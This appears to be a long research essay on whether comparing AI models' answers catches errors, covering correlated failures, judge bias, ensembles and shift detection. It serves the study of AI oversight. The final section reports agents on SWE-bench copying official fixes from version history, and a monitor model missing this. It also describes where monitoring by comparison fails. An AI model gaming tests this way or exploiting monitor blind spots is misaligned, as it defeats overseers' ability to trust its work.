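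Some engineers also proposed testing programs without an answer key by running two versions on many inputs and treating an output as correct whenever the two agreed. An overseer who compares two language models likewise assumes that the two make errors independently.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data, computed 240 intermediate true-or-false results, and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and admitted a program to the experiment only after it had passed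 200 random test cases.

They then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong. By this strict standard the programs were still very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But they failed together far more often than their individual failure rates would predict:

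| Programs failing on the same input | Expected number of inputs if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | about 126 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | fewer than 1 | 704 |

On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The joint failures included programs from both universities, so a habit taught at only one of them can't explain them.

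Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs and a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.004%, roughly a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the students' programming casual, the 200 test cases inadequate and the problem too small for the programs to differ much. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own later experiment, in which six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance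 and only one pair of faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson reply that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 cases were only a final screen. The specification in the later UCLA experiment was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left those programmers less freedom to write different programs.

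Their most important answer is that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. A vote fails when most of the programs fail on the same input, whatever the reason. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The critics had not published a test of whether their own programs failed together. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, whose researchers included one of the critics, did test this and also rejected independence.

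Knight and Leveson clearly have the stronger argument about independence, but they claim only that the assumption failed for this problem. It was still unknown whether a stricter process would make joint failures much rarer, because neither side had a controlled comparison.

### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

Knight and Leveson counted joint failures whether or not the programs produced the same wrong output. An overseer who compares two models' answers needs to know both how often they fail together and how often their wrong answers match. The share of the first model's errors that the verifier leaves unchallenged is

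P(verifier wrong, given first model wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given both wrong)

If the verifier errs on 40% of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and their wrong answers match in 60% of those cases, then comparing their answers misses 24% of the first model's errors. Most audits of language models report only how often both models are wrong, only how often their wrong answers match, or a mixture of the two, so their figures can seem to conflict more than they do.

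*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured the second factor using published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. The lower part of the table shows regression estimates of how the agreement rate changes with the characteristics of the two models.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
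| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| The same, if models chose wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of a shared developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of a shared base architecture | +7.6 points | – |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random.

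In the study, more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, accuracy had a much larger effect than a shared developer, but on Hugging Face, a shared architecture had a somewhat larger effect than a one-standard-deviation increase in both models' accuracy.

Random choice among the wrong options is also too low a baseline. Suppose a question has three wrong options, one of them absurd. If two models avoid the absurd option and otherwise guess, they will choose the same wrong answer half the time when both are wrong. If they can both rule out the same two wrong options, they will always match when both are wrong. More accurate models can presumably rule out more options, so their remaining errors should fall on the most plausible ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges this possibility. It would explain some of the increase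 in shared errors with accuracy, even if developers are not building their models in more similar ways. The overseer misses the error in either case.

### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Two good models agree on most questions simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

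κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. For a question with options o, this is

Σₒ p₁(o) p₂(o)

averaged over all questions. Using probabilities means that two models with nearly equal preferences, such as 49% to 51% and 51% to 49%, don't count as total opposites.

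Expected agreement describes two imaginary models that are just as accurate but otherwise unrelated. If the real models give the right option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has k options, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. If the number of options varies, Goel and colleagues average 1/(k − 1) over the questions.

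Suppose each question has four options and each model puts all its probability on one answer. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.81 + 0.01/3 ≈ 81.3% of questions, so κ is 0. If two models that are each right only 50% of the time also agreed on 81.3% of questions, κ would be 0.72, because their expected agreement is only 33.3%.

Goel and colleagues describe κ as a measure of overlap in mistakes, but it also rises when two models get the same questions right. The table compares two invented pairs of models in which each model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly.

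| Pair | Agreement | κ | First model's errors left unchallenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Err on the same questions, always with different wrong answers | 80% | 0.42 | 0% |
| Err independently, but always with the same wrong answer when both err | 68% | 0.08 | 20% |

The first pair looks far more similar, but comparing answers would catch all of its errors. A high κ is a good reason to suspect that two models share errors, but an overseer can't use it to work out how many errors a comparison will miss.

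### The trend with capability

Goel and colleagues calculated κ for 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy. They conclude that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as models improve. They worry that people will come to rely on AI oversight just as the models involved develop shared blind spots.

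Because κ mixes two kinds of similarity, this result alone doesn't show that better models give the same wrong answers more often. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured matching wrong answers directly and also found more of them among better models. Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence that this happens on multiple-choice questions, though they aren't fully independent because both used models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. Both also compared strong and weak models at one time and didn't follow developers' successive releases.

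### Effects on models used as judges

Many developers use one model to grade another, and shared errors distort the grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* treated each judge's own answers as the answer key. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly, a weaker model answers 60% correctly, and the weaker model misses every question the judge misses. The judge marks all of the weaker model's correct answers as correct, which accounts for 60 points. On the 20% of questions that both miss, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which adds another 12 points, so the judge reports an accuracy of 72%. If their errors were independent, the reported accuracy would be 52.8%, below the true 60%.

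In the real data, judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

Goel and colleagues ran a more realistic test of judges, in which nine models graded written answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

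The average correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it graded was 0.84. Much of this is legitimate, since capable judges resemble capable models and should score them highly. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the nine judges' correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, so some favouritism seems to remain. They note that they have not shown that similarity causes it. Showing this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

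### Correlated errors in forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for shared errors in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three developers, each estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, but excluding the questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty barely changed the average (0.78).

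With the formula for the effective number of opinions, three models with an average correlation of 0.771 are equivalent to

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.771) ≈ 1.18

independent ones. Spiro puts the number at about 1.3, but that is what the formula gives for an unlimited number of such models (1/0.771). Averaging the three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

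The correlation is a poor measure of shared mistakes, however, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Two perfect forecasters would give every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads. Both would be off by 0.5 in the same direction each time, so their errors would have a correlation of 1, though neither had made a mistake. Forecasts of real events have the same problem to the extent that the events are unpredictable. Spiro compares 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if unpredictable outcomes contribute as much to the human figures.

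All three models put the chance of "yes" too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of shared mistakes. Their Brier scores were between 0.161 and 0.183, while the combined forecast of the site's human users scored 0.084 (lower is better). Much of the models' error was therefore avoidable, at least for people with the information those users had. A more informative test would measure how far each model's forecasts were from the human forecast, rather than from the outcome, and check whether those differences are correlated across models.

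### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fifteen models answered 305 questions with four options each. Gemini was the most accurate, at 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 reached 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models chose the right answer.

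The majority vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and about ten points above their average of 74.6%, so Manrique and colleagues are too pessimistic in concluding that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. Voting would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. But it fell far short of the roughly 98% accuracy that a majority vote would reach if the 15 models made independent errors and each were 74.6% accurate.

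When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is higher than the 60% on HELM, but the two figures may not be comparable. If the 87% is the share of the models that erred that chose the most common wrong option, it would be high even by chance on questions that only one or two models missed.

In this test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so at most five of 100 unanimous answers were wrong. Those five are doubtful examples of a shared misconception. In two, the keyed answer was an option such as "both" or "none". Another referred to a document the models couldn't see, and Manrique and colleagues classify the other two as ambiguous or as a matter of contested doctrine.

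They also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and the groups matched ability more than developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this comparison includes right answers. Two models that are right on 90.5% and 86.9% of questions must agree on at least 77.4% of them, so some grouping by ability was inevitable. A correction like that of Goel and colleagues would show how much of the grouping comes from errors.

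### Why models share errors

Hard questions can make models fail together even if nothing else connects them. Suppose half the questions on a test are hard, and two models each err on 2% of the easy questions and 38% of the hard ones, independently on each question. Each model errs on 20% of the test. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would err on 4% of questions, but they both err on (0.02² + 0.38²)/2 ≈ 7.2%. Knight and Leveson suggest that something similar may have happened with their programs, since the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were most difficult.

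This explanation is almost certainly partly right, because questions differ in difficulty. It explains why models fail on the same questions, but not why they choose the same wrong answer. It may also explain little of the trend towards greater similarity among more capable models, since Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions.

*Attractive wrong options* would explain the matching answers. On the law questions, models tended to prefer a concrete, plausible option when the right answer was "none of the above", which is consistent with this explanation. The forgotten 180-degree angle is a similar case among human programmers. But no audit tested the idea directly, for example by replacing the popular wrong option and checking whether the models then gave different answers from one another.

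*Common training data* is the most often proposed cause. All the major developers train on large parts of the public internet, but the evidence that this makes their models share errors is only indirect. Across five subject areas, Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' average bias and that of human forecasters before ChatGPT was released. This is consistent with the idea that models absorbed people's biases from their writing, but five areas are very few, and the correlation narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

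Models from the same developer probably have more training data in common, so if common data were the main cause of shared errors, one might also expect these models to share many more errors than other models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found a difference of only two to seven points. This is some evidence against common data as the main cause, unless different developers' data already overlap so much that a little more overlap makes no difference. Settling the question would require training otherwise identical models on separate bodies of text.

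*Training on another model's outputs* could pass on that model's errors directly. The most suggestive case is a pair on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found no public statement of a direct relationship between them. A match this close is hard to explain without a common origin, but that origin could as easily be a shared underlying model as copied outputs. There is hardly any evidence either way for pairs with ordinary levels of agreement.

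Messages between models can spread an error after training. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six agents, built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answer questions over five rounds while reading each other's replies. Jamshidi's amplification factor is above 1 if false claims multiply and below 1 if they die out. It was 0.94 in ordinary runs, so discussion slightly reduced the errors. It rose above 1 only under attack, to 1.12 when several agents coordinated a false claim, 1.28 when the experimenter planted one, and 1.45 when the attack corrupted the agent that judged the answers.

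The factor also depended on how the agents communicated. Under attack, it was 1.18 when the agents formed a ring, 1.37 when every agent could read every other, and 1.45 when a few well-connected agents relayed most of the messages. These figures come from a single experiment and can't explain the results of the other audits, where the models answered separately. But they give an overseer a reason to collect the verifier's answer before the verifier reads the first model's, particularly if someone may be trying to mislead the system.

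### Why repeated errors seldom overlapped

Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeatedly made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly made. This figure is lower than the 60% on HELM mostly because the two have different denominators. The 60% covers only questions that *both* models got wrong, while the 9.6% covers all of Qwen's repeated errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly.

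Suppose, using invented numbers, that Qwen makes 100 repeated errors and Llama answers 70 of those questions correctly. If Llama's wrong answer matches Qwen's on 60% of the other 30, the two models share 18 errors. If Llama gives each of those 18 answers with probability 95%, only about eight will meet Tan and colleagues' requirement that all 15 samples match. A 60% agreement rate and an overlap of about 8% can therefore describe the same two models.

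The form of the questions probably widens the gap. When two models guess at random on a four-option question and both are wrong, they will give the same wrong answer a third of the time. Tan and colleagues asked for answers in the models' own words. A question such as when a library opened has dozens of plausible answers, so two models that guess will seldom agree by chance. The leaderboard figures are also averages over thousands of pairs of models, some of them closely related.

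The low overlap is the better guide for short factual questions with open-ended answers and a more knowledgeable verifier. The audits are more relevant when there are few possible answers, such as when an overseer asks a verifier whether code is safe or whether an action was authorised. If the only possible answers are yes and no, two models that are both wrong always agree, so comparing their answers misses every shared error. The overseer can measure that risk by collecting cases the first model is known to have judged wrongly and counting how many the verifier also gets wrong.

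## Tests on inputs unlike the training data

Most of the experiments so far used trivia, exam and maths questions, which are familiar kinds of input for a language model. Older research on classifiers, networks that sort inputs into fixed classes, suggests that disagreement could be especially useful on inputs unlike the training data. Several networks trained separately on the same data should give similar answers to familiar inputs and different answers to unfamiliar ones.

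### Why separately trained networks diverge

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit the examples. Many sets of weights fit about equally well, and the random starting weights and the order of the examples determine which set a network ends up with. All these networks have to give similar outputs on inputs near the examples, but nothing in the data forces them to agree on inputs far from the examples.

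Suppose the training examples are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Two formulas that fit them perfectly are

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + 0.1x(x − 1)(x − 2)

At x = 1.5, between the examples, the formulas differ by less than 0.04. At x = 5, f gives 5 and g gives 11. An overseer who sees both answers knows that the examples don't determine the correct value there, even without knowing what it is.

This warning appears only if the networks have learned different formulas. If the training procedure favours straight lines, every network will output 5, even if the correct answer is 11. Networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure may well extrapolate in the same way.

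### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) applied this idea in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several networks (five by default) on all the data, each from different random weights and with the examples in a different order, then averaged the networks' probabilities for each class. Giving each network a different random sample of the data made the results worse, because each then learned from fewer distinct examples.

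Averaging also made the predictions more accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. They measured the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which reflects both disagreement between the networks and each network's own uncertainty. For example, the entropy is 0.69 nats if two networks each give 50% to a 3 and 50% to an 8, and also if one gives 100% to a 3 and the other gives 100% to an 8, although only the second pair disagrees. The entropy on letters rose as the researchers added networks. Each network's own uncertainty doesn't depend on how many others there are, so the rise must have come from disagreement.

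Ensembles trained on house numbers were also more uncertain about photographs of objects, and ensembles trained only on pictures of dogs were more uncertain about other ImageNet pictures. In the letter test, every answer was wrong because the networks could only name digits, but they still agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

### A comparison under increasing shift

Real inputs often change gradually, for example when a camera gets dirty or new products appear in a shop. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with several other ways of estimating uncertainty as the inputs moved further from the training data. The tests used photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths; newsgroup posts on new topics; and records of clicks on online adverts, with a growing share of the entries replaced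 by random ones.

The tests measured accuracy and *calibration*. About 90% of the answers a well-calibrated network gives with 90% confidence are right. Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the shift from the training data grew. Ensembles did best on most measures, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single image network didn't help under medium or large shifts, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't seem to come from its size alone.

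One of the other methods, temperature scaling, adjusts a trained network's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar data. It worked well on such data but much less well as the inputs became less familiar. On the advert data, the adjusted probabilities were worse than the original ones. An overseer who sets an alarm threshold using familiar inputs therefore can't assume that the rate of missed errors will be the same on unfamiliar ones.

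Ensembles weren't always best. On distorted digits, a method that learns a range of plausible values for each weight did better than the ensemble, but was hard to apply to larger networks. On the advert data, *dropout*, which switches off random parts of one network, gave better probabilities than the ensemble when over 60% of the entries were random.

### Agreement-on-the-line

An overseer may also want to know how accurate a system is on a new kind of input for which nobody has the right answers. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that one can often estimate this accuracy well from the agreement between networks.

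Miller and colleagues found that if we plot many models by their accuracy on familiar data and on new data, the points often lie close to a straight line. The plot uses a *probit* scale, which replaces each percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. Drawing the line requires right answers for the new data, which the overseer doesn't have. Baek and colleagues built on this finding by showing that the agreement between pairs of neural networks often lies on almost the same line, and measuring agreement requires no right answers.

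The simple version of the method has five steps:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on familiar data with known answers.
2. For each pair of networks, measure how often they agree on the familiar data and on the new data.
3. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b.
4. Check that the points lie close to the line.
5. Estimate each network's accuracy on the new data from Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b, where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to the probit scale.

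CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Its agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is 1.645 on the probit scale, the estimate for CIFAR-10.1 is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 ≈ 1.205, or 88.6% accuracy. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

A more precise version also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new data, and needs at least three networks. The table shows this version's average error in percentage points. The last column shows the error from treating the agreement rate as the accuracy. R² measures how closely the points fit a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

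| New data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Error of the method | Error of plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another newer set) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 (newer photographs) | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 6.70 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from other hospitals) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 6.79 |
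| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 7.35 |

In the last two rows, the agreement rates don't lie close to a line, so the overseer learns at step 4 not to trust the estimate. This is an advantage over methods that fail without warning.

The method also needs the agreement line to match the accuracy line, but nobody can confirm this without the right answers. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement fitted a line almost perfectly, but the slope was 0.839, compared with 0.768 for accuracy. The estimates were off by nearly four points, and step 4 did not detect the problem. The lines also failed to match for other kinds of model, such as random forests and linear classifiers, so the match is an unproven pattern seen in neural networks.

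The method would fail badly if the networks made the same mistakes on the new data, because their agreement would stay high while their accuracy fell. In the extreme case, agreement wouldn't change at all, so the slope would be 1 and the intercept 0, and the method would estimate that a network with 95% accuracy on the original data also had 95% accuracy on the new data.

### Training a model to disagree

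The networks in an ordinary ensemble diverge only if they reach different solutions by chance. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) deliberately look for a different solution in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. *Covariate shift* means that the inputs change while the right answer to any given input stays the same, and they call it harmful if the classifier may no longer work well on the new inputs.

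The test trains a second classifier to give the right answers on the old training data and to contradict the deployed classifier on a small batch of new inputs. If the new inputs are familiar, the second classifier's training on the old data should force it to agree with the deployed classifier on them too. If they are unfamiliar, it can contradict the deployed classifier without getting worse on familiar data. In the earlier example, g contradicts f in this way at x = 5.

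Agreement on the old data has to take priority, so with a batch of 50 new inputs, each disagreement gets a weight of 1/51. Contradicting the deployed classifier on all 50 inputs then counts for less than one extra right answer on the old data. The software trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the inputs that the previous ones did not contradict. It then compares the share of contradicted inputs with the shares from 100 similar runs on familiar batches, and raises an alarm if the new share is higher than in 95% of them.

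The next table shows how often each test detected a real shift with batches of 10 and 50 inputs, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The heart-disease records came from different countries.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23% → 74% | 10% → 13% | 2% → 32% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% → 68% | 14% → 82% | 13% → 64% |
| Trained to disagree, disagreement | 37% → 83% | 97% → 96% | 24% → 82% |
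| Trained to disagree, entropy | 35% → 92% | 97% → 100% | 45% → 100% |

The Camelyon17 column is the most informative. Disagreement within an ordinary ensemble almost never revealed that the tissue came from a different hospital, while the classifiers trained to disagree could usually detect this from ten images. With 50 images, the ordinary ensemble's entropy usually revealed the shift too, so its networks had presumably become less confident while still agreeing on the class. The heart-disease comparison is less direct because the new method used decision trees there and the ordinary ensembles used small neural networks.

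An alarm applies to the whole batch and doesn't identify individual wrong answers. Disagreement was somewhat related to individual errors, since accuracy was higher on inputs where none of the new classifiers had contradicted the original one. But all three shifts in the table made the original classifiers less accurate, so these results don't show whether a harmless shift would also set off an alarm. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that the test can fail if the type of model is too limited, as it would in the earlier example if the second classifier could only learn straight lines.

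### Fine-tuned language models

Developers train a large language model once, at great expense, and often adapt it to a task with a short period of further training called *fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning several copies of one model changes their weights only slightly, so the copies may all respond to unfamiliar inputs as the original would.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested whether Baek and colleagues' method still works in this situation. The experimenters varied one thing at a time between copies: the random starting weights of the *head* (a small final layer added for the task), the order of the training examples, or which 10% of the examples each copy saw. They then used agreement between the copies to estimate performance on new data. The table shows the average error of these estimates as a percentage of the true score.

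| What differed between copies | Distorted photographs | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Whether one sentence implies another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of examples | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Choice of examples | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

The photograph tasks used CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and the text tasks used GPT-2 and OPT, two early language models. Copies that differed only in the order or choice of training examples agreed nearly as often on new data as on familiar data, so the estimates were too optimistic. Randomising the head made the copies' errors different enough for the method to work. Combining models with different original training also worked on the language tasks.

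These models are tiny by current standards, and the main experiments had them choose a class or mark a passage of text instead of writing an answer. Users of a commercial chatbot can't randomise its head. They can sample it repeatedly, but every sample comes from the same weights, so the argument about separately trained networks doesn't apply. Using chatbots from different developers is closer to the original idea, provided their training was different enough.

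Comparing models catches aberrant outputs only if the models diverge, and that condition may be getting harder to meet. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the judgements of language models with each other and with those of human readers. On its scale, the agreement score was 0.056 for two models from 2024 and 0.178 for two from 2026. Agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, so some of the increase may come from better judgement. The comparison also can't separate the effect of newer models from that of larger ones, and it didn't test unfamiliar inputs. Still, the result is a reason for an overseer to measure how often current models diverge before relying on their disagreement.

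### Languages with little training data

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested warning signals on input that is rare in training data but not completely new. Four Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. One signal came from a small classifier that used the model's internal activations and was trained on marked answers in the same language. The figures below are averages over the four models, calculated from the published percentage changes.

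| Language | Capitals: right answers | Capitals: AUROC | Humanities exam: right answers | Humanities exam: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.79 | 66% | 0.79 |
| German | 64% | 0.75 | 56% | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.71 | 46% | 0.66 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.74 | 42% | 0.62 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.70 | – | – |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the detectors are relatively stable, because their AUROC falls by a much smaller percentage than the models' accuracy. This is fair for capitals, but the comparison is misleading for the exam, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 but only 25% accuracy on four-option questions. From English to Bengali, the detector and the models both lost nearly 60% of their advantage over guessing.

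The marking adds some uncertainty. The software checked whether the model's reply contained the reference answer. For capitals in the four other languages, its marks matched human judgement only 80% to 82% of the time, mostly because names can have several spellings, so some answers marked wrong were correct.

The detector was also much less reliable on inputs unlike its own training data. A version that read the model's attention scores had an AUROC of about 0.80 on capitals in English. After training only on English answers, it scored about 0.62 in German and 0.52 in Urdu, which is close to guessing. Training on all five languages recovered most of the loss, but an overseer would need marked answers in the unfamiliar language to do this, and often doesn't have them.

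Semantic entropy and a version of SelfCheckGPT, which don't need marked answers, did worse than the trained classifiers in every language. For capitals, the published ratios imply that semantic entropy's average AUROC differed from its English value by about 10 points in Bengali and 12 in Urdu, compared with about 5 and 9 for the classifier in the table. Datta and colleagues didn't test disagreement between models.

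Models can become much less certain in an unfamiliar language. On questions about capitals, the entropy of Mistral-24B's token probabilities was 0.33 in English and 1.76 in Urdu. An alarm that uses an entropy threshold set on English questions would probably flag many correct Urdu answers. An AUROC calculated separately for each language doesn't reveal this problem.

### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong answers and aberrant behaviour

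An overseer who sees models disagree might conclude that the input is unfamiliar, that the answer is wrong, or that the system is behaving aberrantly. Each of these can be true without the others. A classifier may correctly classify a slightly rotated 7 even though its training data contained none. A language model may get a date wrong when answering an ordinary question. An agent may handle a new situation skilfully while pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

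Disagreement between models is best supported as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs, which both ordinary ensembles and classifiers trained to disagree could often do. But ordinary ensembles almost always missed the change of hospital in the tissue images, and models may not disagree about an unfamiliar input that looks familiar, like the letter "I".

For wrong answers on inputs unlike the training data, the strongest result is about average accuracy. Baek and colleagues could often estimate a network's accuracy on a new set of images to within about two percentage points, but an estimate of 88% doesn't show which 12% of the answers are wrong. Some evidence on single inputs comes from *Great Models Think Alike* (2023), which is unrelated to the similarly titled paper by Goel and colleagues. It compares which training images two networks treat as most similar to a new image. Classifiers were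 more accurate on ImageNet pictures where these rankings matched. Those pictures are familiar kinds of photograph, though, so the result doesn't show much about how well the measure would work on unfamiliar ones.

These experiments tested only for wrong answers, and their results may not carry over to other aberrant behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Suppose an overseer trains five such agents separately and then moves the coin. The agents will go different ways if some learned to reach the coin and others learned to run right, but they will all agree if all five learned to run right. The original agent's behaviour suggests that training tends to produce agents that run right, so separately trained copies would often share that goal.

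Training a second agent to behave like the first on the old levels but differently on the new ones might work better. If this succeeded, the overseer would learn that the old levels were compatible with more than one goal. However, Ginsberg and colleagues tried their method only on classifiers. Even a successful test on agents wouldn't reveal which of the goals the first agent had learned.

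## Evidence from AI agents and from everyday use

The experiments described so far compare answers. An *agent*, a language model that carries out a task by running commands and editing files, can reach a correct answer in a way nobody intended. On SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, some agents found the official fix in the project's version history and copied it. Running the task again would not reveal the copying, because the copied code is correct every time. Mouzouni's certificates for agents would also miss it, because they are based on sampled answers.

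Asking another model to watch the agent may not help either. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed one of these look-ups to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything was suspicious. The model classed it as a routine part of an investigation. When they added a description of the known trick, it flagged the look-up immediately. This is a single example, but it illustrates how judges in general may recognise only the kinds of misconduct they have been told about.

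### Comparing what agents do

Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, looks for actions that are common in one group of agents and uncommon in others. The groups can be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different sets of tasks. The tool leaves the verdict to a person:

1. The software splits each agent's record into single actions, such as opening a file or running a test.
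2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason. It leaves out the names of files and projects, so that the same kind of action in two projects gets nearly the same summary.
3. A second model converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of 3,072 numbers chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then flattens these lists into a two-dimensional map.
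4. For each group, the software estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
5. A person looks at actions from the areas where the difference is large and decides whether they are acceptable.

With K groups, the difference for group g at point p of the map is

Δ(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p)

where f is a group's density and the sum covers every other group h. Suppose a small area of the map holds 6% of one model's actions, 1% of a second model's and none of a third's. Treating these shares as densities, the difference for the first model is 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 points.

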